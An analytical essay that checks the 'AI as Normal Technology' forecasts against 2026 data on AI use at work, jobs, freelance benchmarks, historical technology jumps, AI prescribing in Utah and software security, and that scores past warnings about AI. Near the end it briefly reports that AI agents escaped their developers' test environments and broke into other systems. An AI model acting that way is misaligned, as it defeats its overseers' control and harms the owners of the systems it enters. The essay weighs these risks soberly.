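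Horses are a closer match for workers whom nobody needs. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Farmers replaced them not out of hostility but because a tractor did the same work for less than the cost of feeding a team. The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike horses, can vote, own land and foresee that they might be replaced.

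## Is AI following the pattern of earlier technologies?

By the end of 2026, ChatGPT had been available to the public for four years. That is too short to show whether AI will take decades to change the economy, but long enough to compare some early predictions with what has happened so far.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known forecast of slow change in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect diffusion to take decades even if AI methods improve quickly, because people have to change their habits and much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down where an AI could learn it.

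They expected AI to spread most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. In an earlier study, they had listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, for example by predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of that software still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

A forecast measured in decades can hardly be proved wrong in its first few years. "AI as Normal Technology" also makes two predictions that are easier to test. It predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction proved wrong, it would weaken the paper's case on safety more than a quick rise in office use would, because that case assumes that people with AI tools can keep up with AI.

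In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. The journalist Thompson (2026) reports in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60 percent.

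Narayanan does not expect such a process to put everyone out of work suddenly. In a 2026 note, he predicts that even if AI could do every task that anyone can specify, people would still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to describe but essential. He regards this human bottleneck as good for safety. He thinks people could lose control in a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without them, and he would rather regulate that loop than limit computing power. He and Clark disagree about how likely the loop is and how much it would change, but both treat it as a possible break with the past.

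### Hours of work

The best figures on use come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, a repeated national survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In August 2026, 60.8 percent of them used generative AI, and 40.5 percent of those with jobs used it for work. But workers used it for only 5.3 percent of their total working hours, and it saved 2.1 percent of that total.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cited an estimate of 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours for August 2024. Subtracting that from the latest figure would overstate the growth, because the survey's own series starts higher. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives 4.1 percent for the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3 percent for the second quarter of 2026. The August figure is lower, and the trade publication TechInformed reports an estimate of 5.2 percent for January and February. Use has clearly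 grown since 2024, but the survey is too noisy to show whether it grew during 2026.

These figures fit the prediction of slow diffusion so far, but they are weak evidence about the next twenty years. AI's share of working hours rose by 2.2 percentage points in the seven quarters to mid-2026. It will reach half in about 35 years if it keeps rising by the same number of points each year, but in a little over eight if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Technologies often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and nobody can tell from the first few percent of adoption how fast the middle phase will be.

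Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, eighteen years after the first central power stations. AI reached 5 percent of working hours in less than four years. The measures differ, since a person can ask a chatbot a question without reorganising any work, but the comparison does not support the idea that AI is spreading more slowly than electricity did. The Harvard researchers also find that generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such comparisons because a computer was expensive and many people use AI only occasionally.

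A small share of workers gets most of the time savings from AI. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55 percent of workers do not use AI regularly. The 9 percent who say it saves them at least eight hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) likewise describes use at work as widespread but shallow.

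An average can hide people whose work has already changed a great deal. In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, 20 percent of employed adults said that AI now does at least one task they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. Workers also said they accepted 66 percent of AI's output with little revision. They do not seem to be checking it very much, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their time checking and directing AI.

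### Employment

Mass job losses have not appeared. Thompson noted in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, that American economic growth was average and unemployment was under 5 percent. An Atlanta Fed paper found higher productivity and only limited job losses overall, according to TechInformed.

Radiology is a useful test because a famous forecast about it failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. It also has 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, and Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

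Programming is a harder test because AI has advanced furthest there. Narayanan says in his note that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers. The engineers release software only moderately faster, and he thinks it is unclear how much users have gained. This is good evidence that automating a large task within a job does not necessarily eliminate the job.

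However, national unemployment can stay low while one profession shrinks or employers stop hiring beginners. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that copywriters and translators have lost many jobs. The unemployment figures are strong evidence against the claim that AI has already put millions of people out of work, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it will.

### Paid projects

The fastest change is in the paid work AI can do. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as making an animated advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Human judges compare each result with the work a professional was paid to produce. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

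| Date | Best score |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

The first two figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 achieved it. The next-best models in the comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 percent.

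Part of the rise came from better ways of running the models. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised its work. But employers can use such tools too, so the higher scores still reflect the quality of work they could get from AI.

This index is much closer to ordinary paid work than the examinations that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised in 2025, when they pointed out that a model which passes the bar exam may still be a poor lawyer. Their criticism applies less to a model whose finished work a client would accept. But Brand and Burnham point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the projects are clearly defined and self-contained. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with their complaints, so even a perfect score would not mean that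 AI could do the whole job.

Checking the work is also difficult. When an earlier model, GPT-5.5, had to design a bathroom, it used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model was malformed. When the Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human judges with an AI, the AI accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted only 6.25 percent. Until AI judges become more reliable, people will have to open the files and check the work themselves.

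The cost of checking AI's work may explain why its use has grown so much more slowly than its ability, and could also make its use grow suddenly. Suppose a professional charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $150 and checking the result costs $50. A client could try the AI first and hire the professional if it failed. This would cost $705 on average if the AI succeeded 15.8 percent of the time, and $552 if it succeeded 41.3 percent of the time. Trying the AI first becomes cheaper than going straight to the professional once the success rate passes one in three, so many clients with similar costs would switch at about the same time, even if the rate had been rising smoothly.

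Using AI for freelance work may also require less of the reorganisation that slowed the electrification of factories. A company that buys an advertisement does not have to reorganise to buy it from an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems strongest for hospitals, courts and large firms, and weakest for work that people already buy in separate pieces.

### How often technology jumps

The rise in this index could be part of a normal trend or a sudden leap. AI Impacts searched the history of other technologies to find out how common such leaps are.

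AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than expected on the earlier trend. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the progress came 95 years early. A jump is "large" if it equals at least a century of progress, and "robust" if it is clearly out of line with the earlier trend.

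The researchers examined 38 trends, and 12 of them (32 percent) had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused all of these jumps. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic was about 2,000 years ahead of the previous trend in carrying messages, and nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy per unit of weight. The researchers found no jump of even ten years in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet transformed the field.

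The 32 percent figure is too high for technology in general because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. The trends also covered long periods, and on average each had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, or roughly a 1 percent chance per decade. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and suggested that perhaps a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8 percent of the 50.

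This record supports the expectation that progress will usually not come in sudden jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the research as a help in thinking about abrupt progress in AI, and it is a more useful starting point than a few famous inventions. But a jump in one measure of a technology need not mean a jump in its effects. Atomic bombs released far more energy for their weight than earlier explosives, yet AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

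The method can also miss rapid progress when the existing trend is already fast. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by about 1.5 points a month. At that rate, going from 15.8 to 41.3 percent would have taken 17 months, but it took four. The gain therefore came about a year early, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires even for a moderate jump. Even an overnight rise to 100 percent would have been less than five years early. AI could go from failing at nearly all of these projects to completing all of them within two years without producing a jump by this definition. A low base rate of jumps is therefore not evidence that people will have decades to adapt.

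### Prescriptions in Utah

Medicine is a good test of the prediction that uptake will be slow where mistakes can do serious harm. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state was letting an AI from Nolla Health prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

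The new pilot loosens supervision in stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on a doctor checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin.

The pilot is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, that organisations would give an AI larger jobs only after it had done small ones well. The mistakes the AI can make in the pilot are mostly minor, and doctors can correct them. The pilot also shows that regulators can set such conditions before anyone has been hurt.

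However, the stages depend on the number of patients, not time. A popular service could treat 500 people within days, before slow side effects appear. The patient samples are also small. If the AI made no serious errors with the first 100 patients, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its serious error rate at about 3 percent. If it made none with 500, the limit would be 0.6 percent. A 0.6 percent rate may be acceptable for acne cream but would be alarming for a drug that can kill.

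Utah's decision also came sooner than one might have expected from a 2025 essay that found modern AI almost absent from important decisions about people. One state's pilots cannot show how fast medicine as a whole will change, but they do show that a state can be cautious about each step and still move quickly.

### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In a May 2026 essay, Thompson wrote that "AI as Normal Technology" was one of the best and wisest pieces of writing he had seen about AI. He agreed with its account of jobs and growth. He also accepted that new technologies normally bring financial bubbles, powerful monopolies and an early period of poor safety, and that none of these had ended the world.

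He was much less reassured about danger. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argued that AI models develop abilities that even their makers did not expect, and that some of these could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. He thought this made AI abnormal and could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping a company from selling a product because it is too dangerous.

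In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan treated misuse separately from their forecast about jobs. Attackers can use AI before organisations adopt it, so Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on whether societies invest in resilience. The survey figures on working hours are therefore not evidence either way about misuse.

They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not doing the harm, or bypasses the usual legislative process. They think such measures can be right but need a stronger justification than ordinary ones.

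The argument's main historical example is encryption, which makes messages unreadable to outsiders. In the 1990s the American government feared that encryption would help criminals. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a backdoor that would let the police read encrypted messages, and investigated a programmer for releasing his work. Courts and later officials removed most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Criminals do use it, so the danger was real, but most people came to think the benefits outweighed the harm.

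The encryption example shows that governments can restrict a useful technology too much, but not that restricting AI would be the same mistake. Encryption mainly protects people, while an AI that finds security flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that programmers have for years had automatic tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they helped defenders most, because defenders funded much of the work and had better access to their own systems.

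Thompson's worry about unexpected abilities remains difficult for both sides, because a government cannot ban an ability nobody has noticed and a hospital cannot prepare a specific defence against it. General measures such as backups, spare equipment and quick repairs would still help, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done too little to put them in place. Resilience requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to cooperate, and the two describe the American government as bad at that kind of work. Their preferred policy may be better than restricting AI but still fail because nobody carries it out.

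### Software flaws in 2026

Software security was the first large test of resilience. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of the flaws, roughly the same share as before.

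The doubling shows that AI has become very good at helping people find flaws. That is not bad in itself, because the flaws already existed and can be repaired once somebody reports them.

Although the share of flaws that attackers exploit held steady, the number they exploit seems to have roughly doubled, along with the number recorded. At 1.4 percent, attackers exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000. The steady share is evidence against the worst fear, that attackers would exploit a much larger share of the flaws AI found. But it does not show that the damage stayed the same, and attackers may yet exploit recently recorded flaws. Measuring the damage requires knowing how many systems each attack reached and what it cost.

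Repairs are the weakest part of the record. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent. The true share may be higher if some repairs were missing from the ledger, and many reports may have been too recent for anyone to act on.

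Large companies can fix security flaws much better than the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software in their spare time. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Microsoft credited AI for the volume. It has thousands of engineers and can send fixes to its customers automatically.

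Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI helps defenders therefore holds best where defenders have money and staff. Elsewhere, finding flaws is now much easier than fixing them. If AI finds 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers can repair 400, 7,200 known flaws are still open after a year. If attackers get an equally good AI a few months after the defenders, they can find many of the same flaws. Using more AI to find flaws would add to the backlog unless someone also paid for repairs.

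The year's figures support a policy of building resilience more than they support confidence that resilience will develop by itself. They don't suggest that the internet is about to collapse. They cover ordinary software flaws, so they provide little evidence about a biological attack or an AI that escapes human control.

### Scoring the warnings about AI

AI now has its own history of warnings, which people can sort in the same way as warnings about older technologies.

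An early alarm about AI came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text it was given. OpenAI worried that people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam, so it released only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

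OpenAI's warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. Delaying the full model's release probably prevented little harm, because two researchers from Brown University published a copy in August and no wave of fake news followed. The warning was more accurate about where the technology was heading, since people now use far more capable models to write fraudulent emails and fake articles. The delay, which OpenAI called an experiment, was also a small burden on other researchers, who went without one program for nine months.

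Warnings about cyberattacks have turned out to be more accurate. In 2018 *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, warned that AI would make attacks cheaper and allow more of them. The figures for 2026 show that the danger was real. It is too early to say whether people are preventing the harm or just bearing it. Precautions by developers may have reduced it. Anthropic, for instance, offers the public a version of its strongest released model with safeguards against misuse, and requires organisations to apply for the version meant for security research.

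In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. No such pause took place, and developers have since built much more powerful systems without a catastrophe. But the signatories had claimed that nobody could reliably control such systems, not that the next generation of models would end the world, so the lack of a catastrophe does not refute them.

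In 2026, AI agents left their developers' test environments and broke into other systems. These incidents confirm that limits around an AI can fail. But people stopped the agents and could study what had happened, so the warning that people could permanently lose control is still untested.

| Warning | What has happened | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI will soon make radiologists unnecessary (2016) | The Mayo Clinic employs more of them | False alarm |
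| People will misuse GPT-2 on a large scale (2019) | OpenAI found no strong evidence of this | False alarm |
| AI will make cyberattacks easier (2018) | Recorded and exploited flaws have roughly doubled | Real danger, partly absorbed |
| AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years (2025) | Unemployment was under 5 percent in May 2026 | Untested until the deadline passes |
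| People could permanently lose control of AI (2023 and earlier) | Some agents have escaped limits for a time | Untested |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the prediction about office jobs in May 2025, and it is about three and a half years too early to call it a false alarm.

These five examples are not a fair sample, so they cannot show what percentage of warnings prove right. They do suggest that false alarms tend to concern a particular system or date, and that warnings about which abilities AI would gain have been more accurate.

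### Crying wolf

Critics say people have heard these warnings too often. Sinha (2026) writes in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that fears about AI safety have taken over public debate at least once a year since the 2023 letter. This last happened in September 2026, after one of the agent incidents and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha thinks such talk distracts lawmakers from how AI systems really work.

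In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the American computer scientist Newport (2026) answers Coxon and his colleagues more directly. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and that AI companies hide this by saying their models will work out how, an idea he traces to the 1960s. If he is right about the technology, the warning is a false alarm. But the age of the idea is weak evidence against it, because nobody in the 1960s had an AI that could write software, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

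Even some people who share the concern accept part of the criticism. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that "some of the least sensible voices" dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, and that they made a backlash inevitable by demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. By 2025 and 2026, many political decisions about AI were based on its opportunities rather than its risks. Amodei runs a company that would have to obey any strict rules, so he has an interest in which demands count as extreme. But a backlash does harm even when the precaution itself took little money or effort.

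People who warn about everything also give little guidance. Suppose one in every 20 new AI models is dangerous. If someone warns about all 20, the chance that any given one is dangerous is still 5 percent. If someone else warns about only four, including the dangerous one, the chance for each of those four is 25 percent. Developers can make their warnings more useful by saying in advance which test results would worry them, and by saying publicly when a model turns out to be safe, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

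It is fair to accuse someone of crying wolf when they repeatedly predict a disaster by a certain date and it does not happen, but less fair when they warn about conditions that have not yet arisen. For example, an engineer may warn every year that a dam will break if the reservoir fills to the top. If the reservoir is never more than a third full, nine years without a break are not evidence against the warning, because the water was never high enough to test the dam.

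AI systems have become much more capable since 2023, so some of the years without a disaster are evidence against the view that models at today's level would already be uncontrollable. They are much weaker evidence about models that can do nearly everything better than people. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast it will get there. Someone can have been right for years that AI would learn to write software and do paid work, and still be badly wrong about when it becomes dangerous.
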